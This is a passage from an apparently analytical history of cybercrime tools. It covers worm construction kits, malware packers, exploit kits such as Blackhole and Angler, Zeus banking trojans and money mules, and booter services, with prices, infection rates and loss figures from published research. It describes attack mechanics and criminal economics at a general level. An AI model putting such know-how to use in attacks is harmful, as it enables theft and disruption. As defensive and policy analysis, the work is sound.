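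In February 2001 a worm made with a kit finally caused a worldwide outbreak, within a day or so of its release. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands who by his own account could not program, downloaded the VBS Worm Generator, a kit by an Argentine hobbyist, and used it to make the worm. It arrived as an email attachment that appeared to be a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Anyone who opened it ran a script that sent the same message to everyone in their Outlook address book. De Wit turned himself in that week, and a Dutch court later sentenced him to 150 hours of community service.

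De Wit probably had no more skill than the average user of VCL, but his worm spread by email. A boot virus spread only when someone carried a disk to another machine, often in the same office. An email worm could reach hundreds of people in several countries within seconds, and each of them received it from somebody they knew. Suppose that every infected computer sends the worm to 50 people. If 5 per cent of them open the attachment, each infection causes 2.5 more on average and the worm spreads quickly. If 1 per cent do, each causes only 0.5 more and the worm dies out. Small changes in people's behaviour or in the email program can therefore determine whether there is an outbreak.

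Two handwritten worms, Melissa in 1999 and LoveLetter in 2000, had already used the same method without a kit and spread further. The kit let someone who lacked the skill to write such a worm repeat the attack. Another worm from the same generator, Homepage, followed in May 2001. These attacks depended on email programs that let a message run a script with one click, so the opportunity shrank as Microsoft and network administrators blocked such attachments. Kits were available in 1992, but they caused outbreaks only after email removed a second bottleneck besides skill, the slow exchange of disks.

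### A new file for every victim

Mutation returned in the 2000s in a form that was harder to defeat. Criminals writing malware for profit used packers, programs that compress or encrypt another program and restore it in memory when it runs. They could repack the same malware on their own servers every few minutes, or for each visitor to a web page. Researchers had been able to take apart Dark Avenger's engine because every virus that used it had to include it, but with server-side repacking they saw only the finished files.

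Emulation also became harder. Virus Bulletin's *Improving proactive detection of packed malware* (2006) explains that the viruses of the 1990s were small, needed little memory and usually decrypted each byte with a few instructions. An emulator could decrypt one in a few hundred to a couple of million steps. Packed malware could be far larger and take much more work to unpack.

The number of samples grew enormously. White and colleagues had counted three or four new viruses a day in 1995. Symantec counted more than 286 million distinct malware variants in 2010, or about 780,000 a day. The 1992 Virus Bulletin test used 150 polymorphic files, whereas AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test September 2012* (2012) used 240,859 malware samples. Such counts are a poor guide to harm, but the volume of files made it hopeless to write a signature for each one.

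Antivirus companies kept signatures for known malware but stopped relying on them alone. Their products began to watch what a program does, such as changing other programs or recording keystrokes, and to use statistical models that judge a file by many features at once. They also looked files up in online databases. A file that millions of customers have run for years is probably safe, while one that nobody has seen before is suspicious. Repacking malware can therefore help expose it, because each new copy is missing from the database. This method requires a permanent online service and causes false alarms for small software makers whose legitimate programs are also rare.

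### Did these tools cause a shift?

The mutation engines and construction kits of the early 1990s count as absorbed, if infections can stand in for losses. The infection rate in IBM's sample was about the same in 1995 as in 1991, even before adjusting for growth in computer use. Infections rose later, but email and infected documents explain that rise better than kits do. A kit did help one unskilled author cause the Anna Kournikova outbreak, but the uplift did not last.

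It is less certain whether the engines caused a shift by adding to the work of defence. Antivirus companies had to build and maintain emulators, which made scans slower for their customers. But emulation then made each new polymorphic virus about as easy to handle as an ordinary one, and nobody measured the total burden. The engines caused a small shift of this kind at most. Server-side repacking more plausibly caused one, since it forced companies to run large online systems indefinitely, but it belonged to a criminal industry that had something to sell, and Dark Avenger's engine did not create that industry.

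## Exploit kits, 2006 to 2017

From 2006 until about 2016, the criminals who repacked their malware every few minutes could use exploit kits to get it onto victims' computers. The Anna Kournikova worm spread only when people opened an attachment, but a kit could infect a computer whose owner only visited a web page. Security researchers call this a drive-by download.

### From a web page to an infected computer

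*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual sequence of an attack. A visitor opens a page that an attacker has broken into, often on a legitimate site. Hidden code sends the visitor's browser through several intermediate addresses, which obscure the trail, to a server that runs the kit. The kit checks the visitor's operating system, browser and plug-ins, which are added programs, such as Adobe Flash or Java, that let a browser play video or run small applications. It then picks an exploit to match. If the visitor has not installed the update that repairs the flaw, the exploit succeeds, and the computer downloads and runs the payload, which is malware supplied by the kit's customer.

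Customers could follow the results on a control panel. Virus Bulletin's *Exploit kit explosion* (2010) shows a panel for a kit named Liberty, in which a single site had supplied 83 per cent of the visitors.

Sellers usually advertised that a kit would infect 15 to 25 per cent of visitors. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci tested the exploits by running leaked kits against about 40 vulnerable set-ups for each version of Windows XP. Each exploit worked either every time or never, although they had expected success to vary with the state of the browser's memory. A kit's infection rate therefore depended mostly on how many visitors had out-of-date software that one of its exploits worked on. Control-panel screenshots from Blackhole, the most popular kit of its time, showed rates of 9 to 14 per cent.

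### Traffic sellers, kit operators and malware owners

Developers sold early kits for a single fee. One called Phoenix cost $400 in late 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's developer also rented out servers with the kit already installed, for $50 an hour or $500 a month. Grier and colleagues could not explain why the monthly price was only ten times the hourly one. The developer handled the hosting, web addresses and new exploits, so the customer only had to supply visitors and malware.

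Site owners could sell their visitors to traffic services. One, SellMeYourTraffic, paid $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and accepted traffic of any quality. A Russian competitor, Traffbiz, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia. Both sent the visitors to Blackhole servers, so a site owner could earn money from infections without handling an exploit.

Malware owners who wanted to avoid all this could buy infected computers from a pay-per-install service. The customer supplied a program and paid for each computer on which the service installed it. *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, by Caballero, Grier and colleagues, reports prices of $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most popular countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular, mostly in Asia.

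Caballero and colleagues wanted to see who was buying, so they wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders and collected whatever the services distributed. Between August 2010 and February 2011 they made over a million downloads from four services, which yielded 9,153 distinct programs. At least 12 of the 20 malware families that the security firm FireEye listed as most common were distributed through such services. But many of the installations sold by the services did not involve exploit kits. The services bought infections from affiliates, some of whom hid malware in pirated software or tricked people into running it.

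At these prices a dealer could make a good living from American visitors and almost nothing from Asian ones. Ten thousand visits at $3 per thousand cost $30. If the kit infected 10 per cent of the visitors, the dealer had 1,000 computers to sell, worth $100 to $180 in the United States and $7 or $8 in the cheapest countries, before paying rent for the kit. Dealers could sell the same computer several times, but every extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean it, and earlier buyers then lost what they had paid for.

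### A few kits with a few old exploits

Grier and colleagues measured how much malware arrived through kits in the spring of 2012. Google's Safe Browsing service, which visits suspicious pages automatically, supplied 77,353 web addresses that led to attacks. The researchers obtained 10,308 distinct malicious programs from these addresses and a second collection of payloads from Blackhole and Phoenix. They ran the programs on isolated computers and sorted them by behaviour into 32 families. The most common were programs that steal information, fake antivirus software, and droppers, whose operators sell others access to the infected computer.

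At least 47 per cent of the hijacked sites led to a kit. Another 49 per cent led straight to a program file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. (The paper's summary gives the kits' share as 92 per cent of addresses, which appears to include these unclear cases.) Blackhole ran on 29 per cent of the sites that delivered the attack, and the next most common kit, Incognito, ran on 13 per cent. Some kits had many kinds of customer, while others had few. For example, 92 per cent of the sites that led to Incognito installed the banking trojan SpyEye.

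Blacklists were too slow to stop exploit kits. The typical attack site was active for only 2.5 hours. Google listed 22 per cent of attack sites directly, mostly ones that lasted longer. A typical listed site had already been receiving visitors for 17 hours when Google listed it. The hijacked sites that sent visitors to the attack sites stayed in use for weeks, which made them a better target for blocking.

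The kits contained little that was new. *Anatomy of Exploit Kits* (Kotov and Massacci, 2013) examined the source code of more than 30 kits and found that they used very few software flaws, in a rather unsophisticated way. Their main strength was helping customers avoid detection, monitor traffic and manage exploits. The security company Trail of Bits studied 18 exploits from the top 20 kits. The crucial code in all 18 came from a published analysis or an earlier espionage attack, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013). The Kaspersky site Securelist compared the kits' files and found that kit authors also copied from one another.

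Exploit kits contained five to ten exploits at most, and three or four in later years, according to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi, 2018). Criminals kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. They could wait that long because so many people were slow to update their software.

### Blackhole and its successors

According to Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits*, the number of kits on the market grew from 2006, when MPack appeared, until 2013, then dropped sharply in 2014.

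Blackhole appeared in 2010. A copy of its code leaked in May 2011, and security experts feared a flood of imitations, but Virus Bulletin's *Inside black hole part 1* (2012) reported that no such flood had come, probably because a copied kit soon becomes outdated. *Exploit Kits Krawler Framework* (2013), a set of Hack.lu conference slides, reported that Blackhole's developer updated its exploits daily. Anyone with a leaked copy had to find new exploits without that help.

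Java was an especially good target. In October 2012, Java exploits made up 20.67 per cent of the malware reports in Virus Bulletin's monthly table, nearly three times the share of the next entry, though some of the exploits may not have come from kits.

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Dmitry Fedotov, known as Paunch, in October 2013, along with a dozen alleged associates. Group-IB, a Russian security firm that assisted the investigation, said Fedotov had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month (Krebs on Security, 2013). Blackhole cost $1,500 a year, according to the Hack.lu slides. At that price, $50,000 a month corresponds to about 400 subscribers, so the 1,000 were probably not all paying at once. Fedotov and a partner had set aside $450,000 to buy zero-days, according to *Meet Paunch*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. That was nine months' income, a large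 sum for a business that had done well from exploits other people had published. In April 2016 a Russian court sentenced Fedotov to seven years in a penal colony (Krebs on Security, 2016).

Other kits soon divided the market, and by May 2015 one called Angler had begun to dominate it, according to Sophos's *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit*. This is weaker evidence that arrests are useless than it seems, because Fedotov's customers may have started to leave before his arrest. Sophos's news site, Naked Security, had already reported in October 2013 that Blackhole accounted for only a small percentage of new infections.

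### How Cisco estimated Angler's revenue

In October 2015, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an estimate that Angler brought in more than $60 million a year from ransomware alone (Biasini, 2015, *Cisco Talos Thwarts Access to Massive International Exploit Kit Generating $60M Annually*). The calculation started from the logs of one server, which a hosting company, Limestone Networks, had handed over.

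| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that one server attacked in a day | 9,000 | Logs of a single server |
| Share infected | 40% | Cisco's earlier research |
| Servers used in a month | 147 | Traffic from a machine that monitored them |
| Computers infected in a month | About 529,000 | 9,000 × 40% × 147 |
| Share of infections that delivered ransomware | 62% | Cisco's observations |
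| Share of victims who paid | 2.9% | Symantec, through a US government agency |
| Average ransom | $300 | Cisco's observations |
| Ransoms in a month | About $2.9 million | Product of the last four rows |

Over a year, that comes to about $34 million. Cisco attributed roughly half of Angler's activity to this one group and doubled the figure to cover the rest.

The estimate multiplies the rows together, so their errors compound. If the kit had infected 10 per cent of the computers it attacked instead of 40 per cent, the group would have earned under $9 million. Cisco also assumed that 147 servers were all as busy as the one whose logs it had.

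Microsoft's data provide a rough check on Cisco's estimate. In a post reproduced by the security database Vulners, Microsoft reported that Angler infected about 100,000 machines a month in early 2016, while Cisco's estimate implies about a million a month in mid-2015. Microsoft's count is probably too low because it can't see every computer. With that count and Cisco's other assumptions, the ransoms would come to about $6.5 million a year. The true amount could be almost anywhere between that and $60 million. Both figures leave out the infections that delivered other malware.

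### Why kits collapsed in 2016

Microsoft also publishes encounter rates, the share of computers on which its security software reports a threat, whether or not the attack succeeds. Encounters with exploit kits fell steadily for more than a year, then rose by over a third between the third and fourth quarters of 2015, according to Threatpost's *Old Exploits Die Hard, Says Microsoft Report*. Angler was the most common kit, and the rise came just as Cisco and Limestone were cutting off many of Angler's servers, so losing them can't have held kits back much.

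A few months later, kits almost disappeared. According to *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?*, an analysis by the security firm Proofpoint, their activity had fallen 94 per cent from its January high by May 2016, and in early 2017 was still only about a tenth of its level a year earlier.

Arrests explain part of the fall. In the Microsoft data, Angler vanished in June 2016, and reports at the time linked this to the arrest of 50 hackers in Russia. But if Proofpoint's dates are right, most of the fall came before June. Arrests also can't explain why no competitor took over. Angler carried 60 per cent of kit traffic in the first quarter of 2016, according to Cabral (2016), who cites Proofpoint. Losing all of that would still have left 40 per cent of the first-quarter traffic. Two rivals, RIG and Neutrino, grew moderately, but total activity stayed far below that level. In November, Malwarebytes'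 *Exploit kits fall 2016 review* (2016) found that the "new" kits on the market were variants of old ones.

Proofpoint gives more weight to faster updates. Kit operators had seldom needed zero-days because people left their computers unpatched for weeks or months. By 2016, browser and operating system makers were releasing patches faster, so each exploit lost its value sooner. A year after Adobe patched a Flash flaw on 12 May 2016, that flaw was still the newest in any kit, and a fully updated computer was almost certainly safe from the kits.

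Proofpoint also noted that many kits worked better in regions where software piracy was common, because unlicensed copies of Windows did not receive regular updates. The kits and the effect of the Russian arrests were the same everywhere, so updates are the more likely reason for the regional difference. This doesn't prove that updates caused the sudden fall in 2016.

Browser makers had meanwhile restricted plug-ins. Some ran Flash in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Biasini found that Angler's victims in July 2015 overwhelmingly used Internet Explorer, and thought one reason was that Chrome and Firefox either sandboxed Flash or refused to run outdated versions. When two Flash zero-days became public that month, Firefox blocked Flash altogether for a time. Almost 75 per cent of the exploits that Angler delivered used Flash. To Biasini's surprise,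 none used Java, which had topped Virus Bulletin's table less than three years earlier. Because kits now depended so heavily on Flash, the restrictions on it may have contributed to their collapse. Its removal did not, since Adobe only retired Flash at the end of 2020.

Security products also improved. Stock, Livshits and Zorn found in *Kizzle* that kit developers disguised their code differently each time but reused most of the underlying code, as users of mutation engines had done. The researchers built a detector based on this reuse.

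All these defences improved gradually, but kits collapsed within months, possibly because dealers needed a minimum infection rate to make money. If traffic costs $3 per thousand visits and infected American computers sell for 10 to 18 cents each, a dealer breaks even when the kit infects about 2 to 3 per cent of visitors. The server Cisco studied showed a page to 90,000 visitors, attacked 9,000 and infected about 3,600, or 4 per cent of visitors, which is not far above the break-even rate.

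But ransomware had made infections more valuable. On Cisco's assumptions, a ransomware infection earned $8.70 on average, so a gang could have paid much more for each computer and kept using kits at far lower infection rates. More likely, kits were still profitable but another method had become cheaper.

The arrests may have determined when Angler ended, but updates and restrictions on plug-ins better explain why nothing replaced it. Development of kits fell by another 62 per cent in 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's (2018) coverage of a study by the security firm Recorded Future. Recorded Future (2020) found criminals still using a few kits, often to install programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

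### Did the crime only move?

Many attackers turned to email. Microsoft counted more than 500 million messages a quarter carrying programs that download ransomware. These programs reached 13.4 million computers in 2016, while two leading kits, Neutrino and one Microsoft calls Meadgive, reached 4.5 million, according to BetaNews' *Is ransomware in decline or just evolving?* (2017). The figure for the kits excludes Angler.

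Attackers also found new uses for Microsoft Office documents, which people tend to open without hesitation. For some years, only one or two new Office flaws a year had reached the tools that criminals buy. *Office bugs on the rise* (Szappanos, 2018) describes how this changed dramatically over the following 12 months. In 2017, seven of the ten flaws that criminals used most in kits and phishing were in Microsoft products, and three were in Flash, which had previously dominated the list.

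Microsoft's ransomware figures only partly support a sceptic's argument from this evidence that criminals simply switched to email when browsers became harder to attack. Encounters peaked in August 2016, two months after Angler vanished, so losing the leading kit did not immediately reduce the number of attempts. But they fell by almost half in September and kept falling, and a switch to email would not obviously explain that decline.

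Email also requires more of the victim, who has to open an attachment and often click through a warning, whereas a kit needed only an out-of-date browser. The same number of attempts should therefore produce fewer infections by email, unless the messages are unusually convincing. But Proofpoint wrote in 2017 that deceiving people had recently proved far more effective than attacking browsers. Browsers were much harder to attack by then than in 2012, so we can't tell from this comparison whether criminals were better off than before.

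Nobody measured victims' losses from exploit kits separately, so the evidence for a shift comes from infections. Kits became a main route for the most prominent malware of 2012 and remained a serious problem for several more years. They probably caused a lasting shift, if several years counts as lasting. The prices malware owners paid for browser infections suggest that they found kits worth having, although without kits they might have infected nearly as many computers through email and pirated software.

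The rise of exploit kits ended largely because a few companies changed the software on most of the world's computers. Antivirus products had protected only the people who bought and updated them. Automatic browser updates also protected people who had never heard of exploit kits, and left every kit with fewer vulnerable visitors. A criminal whose supplier was arrested could rent a kit from a rival, but the rival's exploits failed on the same updated browsers.

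## Banking-trojan builders and the release of their source code

Exploit kits installed banking trojans on many of the computers they infected, but a trojan's owner earned nothing unless money left a victim's bank account and was not recovered. The British banking industry publishes its losses from this kind of theft every year, so the history of banking trojans can be compared with a record of stolen money. No such comparison was possible for mutation engines or exploit kits.

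### What a buyer of Zeus got

Zeus appeared in 2007. Its builder gave each copy of the trojan the address of the buyer's control server. Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues explain in *Why Them?* that each copy attached itself to the victim's browser and fetched a configuration file from that server. The file listed the banks to watch and what to do on each bank's website. The buyer could change the file at any time, and infected computers picked up the new version at regular intervals.

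Buyers altered banks' pages to request PINs, and some also displayed a false balance so that the victim would not notice the missing money. The browser was connected to the real bank throughout, so checking the web address did not help.

Buyers rarely had to write these alterations themselves. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues examined more than a million pieces of inserted code and found that each appeared 27 times on average, and only about 1 per cent appeared just once. Criminals were evidently sharing, selling or stealing one another's work.

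### From $8,000 to nothing

SpyEye, which did much the same as Zeus, went on sale in 2009 for $700, according to Broadcom's *World of Financial Trojans* (2013). Competition from SpyEye had cut the price of Zeus from as much as $8,000 to about $500 by May 2011, when the source code of Zeus version 2.0.8.9 leaked.

Other programmers built new trojans from the leaked code, including Citadel and Ice IX. Dell SecureWorks found that Ice IX closely resembled Zeus and that its makers had not developed it much further. GameOver Zeus, the most damaging descendant of Zeus, came instead from versions numbered 2.1, which were newer than the leaked one, and a closed group kept it for its own use. Its thefts are therefore poor evidence of the leak's effects.

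Rashid (2011) made the usual forecast in the title of an article, *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*. Security firms reasoned that free code would open banking malware to criminals who could not afford the kit. The leak is a useful test of that reasoning because it happened suddenly and its causes were unrelated to the banks' defences. But competition had already cut the top price by more than 90%, so the leak tested only the effects of saving the last $500 and letting programmers modify the code.

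### Botnets after the leak

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT gave Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues about 11,000 Zeus configuration files from 2009 to early 2013. Each botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by one operator, used its own encryption key to communicate with its control server. The number of keys is therefore a rough count of both botnets and control channels.

The researchers found 1,334 botnets that were active only in the 28 months before the leak and 712 that were active only in the 22 months after it, a fall of about a third, from 48 a month to 33. The number of web domains under attack hardly changed, averaging about 600 a month. About 119 of those domains were new each month, so the criminals were still looking for targets, but they dropped half of all the domains they tried within four weeks.

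The number of botnets may differ from the number of criminals, though, because one person could run several, and more than 60 per cent of the botnets in the sample were active for a single day. The collection may also have missed some botnets that ran Citadel or other descendants, in which case part of the fall was only a switch to those programs. The amount stolen from each bank could also have risen while the number of targeted banks stayed steady.

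The same data suggest that the operation Microsoft led against Zeus control servers in March 2012 had little lasting effect. Activity dipped, but the decline had begun well before the operation, and botnets were soon back at their earlier level. If neither free code nor the loss of servers made a lasting difference, something else was probably limiting the thefts.

### British losses, 2007 to 2016

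British online-banking losses more than doubled in 2008, according to ePayment News' *Garlik's UK Cybercrime Report 2009 Released* (2009), and rose again in 2009, according to Martin's *Overall fall in fraud, but online banking losses rise* (2010). Zeus was spreading in those years, but so was ordinary phishing, which needs no malware. Most of the 2009 losses came in the first half of the year. Out-Law News (2009) put losses for those six months at £39 million, which leaves about £21 million for the second half. Losses were down to £16.9 million in the first half of 2011, when the Zeus code leaked, according to IT Pro's *Online bank fraud down, phone scams up*.

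The yearly loss figures are either net, which exclude money that banks later recovered, or gross, which include it. Professional Security reported that the banks' anti-fraud body, Financial Fraud Action UK, switched from net to gross in 2015, so joining the older series to the newer one creates a false jump. The gross figures and case counts below are from UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019). The net figure for 2012 is from Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, and those for 2013 and 2014 are from The Global Treasurer's *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Increase* (2015). The net figure for 2011 is calculated from the 12 per cent rise in 2012.

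| Year | Net losses (£m) | Gross losses (£m) | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 22.6 | – | – | Zeus appears |
| 2008 | 52.5 | – | – | Phishing sites aimed at British banks increase by 71% |
| 2009 | 59.7 | – | – | SpyEye goes on sale |
| 2010 | 46.7 | 63.7 | – | Banks install new fraud-detection systems |
| 2011 | about 35 | 51.2 | – | Zeus source code leaks; HSBC introduces security keypads |
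| 2012 | 39.6 | 57.0 | 16,355 | Microsoft's operation against Zeus servers |
| 2013 | 40.9 | 58.8 | 13,799 | – |
| 2014 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 16,041 | More scams that trick customers into giving up passwords |
| 2015 | – | 133.5 | 19,691 | Telephone scams drive losses up |
| 2016 | – | 101.8 | 20,088 | Criminals move from malware to scams |

In the two years after the leak, gross losses rose by 15 per cent but stayed below the 2010 total, even without adjusting for growth in online banking. Free trojans might still have done harm in 2008, when banks had weaker defences than in 2011. East & Partners' *UK banking fraud losses at their lowest for a decade* links the 2010 fall to new fraud-detection systems, and Scams Awareness' *UK:Online banking fraud up 71pc despite rise of log-in gadgets* (2014) mentions HSBC's keypads and the card readers that Royal Bank of Scotland and NatWest used for online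 transactions.

Gross losses then more than doubled between 2013 and 2015, but the rise came too late and took the wrong form for the leak to explain it. Between 2012, when the industry began counting cases, and 2015, the number of cases rose by only 20 per cent, while the average loss per case nearly doubled, from about £3,500 to £6,800. If the leak had given many beginners free trojans to use, the number of cases should have risen much more. Financial Fraud Action UK mainly blamed callers who posed as the bank or the police and talked customers into revealing their passwords. Professional Security (2017) reported that in 2016 the organisation found criminals switching from malware attacks on online banking, which the banks' systems were catching, to such scams.

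Growth in online banking accounts for much of the longer-term rise. PYMNTS's *2014 UK Online Banking Fraud Hit $89M* reports that 26.9 million British adults banked online in 2014, which makes the gross loss about £3 per user. According to UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2021* (2021), the share of adults banking online had risen from 53 to 72 per cent by 2019 and losses were £111.8 million, which again works out at about £3 per user.

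The series counts the losses of banks and merchants but not those of customers whose bank refused a refund. This is a serious gap, which Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, pointed out. Nobody knows how large those customers' losses were, or whether refusals became more common.

### Why a stolen password was worth so little

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that stealing passwords was never the hard part of the fraud. They limit the argument to American consumers, whose liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer is capped at $50 by the federal Regulation E, and most banks waive even that.

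Banks that promise refunds must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send her savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. For payments they can't reverse, such as a cash withdrawal or a Western Union transfer, banks require a card and PIN in front of a camera, or identification and a signature.

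Stealing small amounts is a hard way to avoid notice, because it takes many transfers and a customer might notice any one of them. For a thief to take $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10 with at least an even chance of never being caught, (1 − *p*)^1000 must be at least 0.5, where *p* is the chance that the customer notices any one transfer. That means *p* has to be below 0.07 per cent.

Thieves therefore used money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and forward it. Many mules thought they had been hired to work from home as payment agents. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief still has the $8,100, and the mule has lost that amount. If the mule's account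 is empty, a bank bears the loss.

Mules were much scarcer than passwords. Researchers who examined the Torpig botnet found 8,310 banking log-ins in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled a single transfer of just under $10,000. At that rate, using each of Torpig's log-ins for one transfer would have required some 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that stolen log-ins might outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one.

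Florêncio and Herley also point out that sellers offered log-ins for 5 per cent or less of the account balance, which makes no sense if the seller could easily have emptied the account. This evidence is weaker, because these were only asking prices on forums full of cheats, and Florêncio and Herley stress that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale.

If mules were the bottleneck, a cheaper trojan would mostly produce more stolen log-ins that nobody could use, which would explain why the number of targeted banks stayed level after the leak. At least one bank acted on the same idea. Its security architect told Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues that when the bank detected a fraudulent transfer, it let the payment run until it had identified the mule, then stopped the attack. The gang lost a mule every time and never learned which attacks could succeed.

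### Operation Trident Breach

In September 2010 Ukraine's security service detained five suspected leaders of a gang that used its own versions of Zeus, after an international investigation called Operation Trident Breach. The FBI said the gang had tried to steal $220 million over 18 months and had got $70 million, according to Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in eBanking Heists* (2010). Even a well-organised group that could order custom features from Zeus's developer got less than a third of what it tried to steal. The totals do not separate the money that banks blocked or reversed from the money the gang could not collect because it lacked mules.

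The gang had used more than 3,500 mules to rob at least 390 American companies, or about nine mules per company. Some of the mules knew what they were doing, unlike the innocent dupes who end up paying for the theft. The mules whom American authorities charged included dozens of Russians who had allegedly entered the country on student visas.

Regulation E does not cover businesses. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), a blog post by jabenninghoff, records Krebs's objection to the claim that mules were the real victims. He argued that the main victims were small and medium-sized firms, which had to bear the loss themselves. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of $5 million. But recovery varied. An organisation called MECA lost $217,000 and got back $147,000, while a charity, United Way of Massachusetts Bay,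 recovered everything.

Florêncio and Herley estimated that criminals might steal $125 million a year from small businesses if they robbed 1 per cent of 1.25 million firms and took $10,000 from each. The Trident Breach gang robbed a far smaller share of firms but took an average of up to $180,000 from each, because it could divide one company's money among several mules. It took in about $47 million a year, more than the $40 million that all traditional bank robbers in the United States stole annually.

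*GameOver Zeus* (Peterson, 2015) describes a group that began as buyers and sellers of the Zeus kit and grew into a single organisation specialising in taking over corporate bank accounts. Its thefts were estimated at $100 million, but the true total was probably higher because the group operated in many countries and nobody had added up the losses.

### A verdict on the builders

The leak counts as absorbed. British losses stayed close to their previous level for more than two years, and telephone scams explain the later rise better than trojans do. The effect of Zeus's arrival is harder to judge. Net losses in 2013 were still 81 per cent higher than in 2007, so the risk to each online customer rose unless the number of customers grew by at least as much. Phishing also caused some of the increase. Overall, the builders probably belong with the absorbed tools, though this is less certain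 than it is for the mutation engines.

They probably did raise the cost of defence. Banks had to give customers keypads and card readers and screen transfers continuously. In 2015 British banks stopped £524.6 million of attempted fraud through online, telephone and mobile banking, about three times what got through, according to Get Safe Online (2016). If the banks had switched those systems off, the thieves would have returned. Phishing alone would have justified part of the expense, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it trojans made necessary.

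No yearly series comparable to the British one shows whether American small businesses suffered a lasting rise in losses. If they did, organised groups with custom software and thousands of money mules were mostly responsible, and a free copy of Zeus provided neither that software nor the mules.

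## Rented attacks: denial-of-service sites and ransomware affiliates

A criminal who downloaded Zeus for free in 2011 still had to spread it, run a server and find money mules. Booters and ransomware-as-a-service left the buyer much less to do. A booter is a website that floods a chosen target with traffic for a few dollars. Ransomware-as-a-service gives a criminal who has already broken into a company's network the means to extort the company, in return for a share of the ransom. Both removed most of the skill the buyer needed, but only ransomware brought in large sums.

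### What booters sold

A month's subscription to a booter usually cost $10 to $20. The customer named a target and the booter launched the attack. Most attacks used reflection, in which the booter sent small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the servers sent much larger replies to the victim. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical attack as lasting five to ten minutes. Such an attack could cut off a home connection or an unprotected server, but was often too weak to shut down a major site. Customers knocked opponents out of online games, and some teenagers disrupted online exams at their schools.

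One large booter, vDOS, reportedly earned more than $600,000 in two years, but many customers were not very committed. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of those who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

### What police action achieved

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two records of attacks to measure the effect of arrests and website seizures. One covered five years from 2014 and came from honeypots, machines that pose as badly configured servers and log the requests booters send them. The other was the running totals that booters display on their own sites to impress customers.

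The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary a lot, to the honeypots' weekly attack totals from June 2016 to April 2019. The model predicts the number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then multiplies that prediction by e^*b* for the weeks after an event, where *b* measures the event's effect. For an FBI operation in December 2018, *b* was −0.393, which gives a multiplier of 0.675, so attacks were about 32 per cent below the prediction. The model also estimates underlying growth at about 1 per cent a week, which compounds to nearly 70 per cent a year.

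| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Court sentences a man over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Court sentences an author of Mirai | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
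| FBI seizes 15 web domains | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 domains | December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 domains | May 2023 | No clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevented about three weeks' worth of attacks, or some 6 per cent of a year's total. The police may have achieved less than that, because Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction and then matched them to known events. Some of the dips may have had other causes. The Mirai sentencing, for example, coincided with other disruptions.

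Differences between countries make the link more believable. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but did not change significantly in Russia, which is unlikely to extradite anyone. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

Vu and colleagues studied a much larger campaign, which began in December 2022 when police took down 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five reappeared under new web addresses, typically within a day, and the other 23 never came back. All 11 booters that police took down in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. The revived sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both rounds, and new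 small ones made up the difference.

Four separate records of attacks showed the dip of December 2022, so it was probably real, but attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. The records differ much more in the number of attacks they show. Before the seizures, the booters' own counters added up to about 55 million attacks a week, more than a hundred times the number in any other record.

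The cheapest measure may have worked best. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets did not start growing again until August, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Many customers had believed that booters were legal, and the adverts probably put off newcomers. Closing booters had only a brief effect because customers who already wanted an attack could always find another booter.

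### Mirai and the filtering companies

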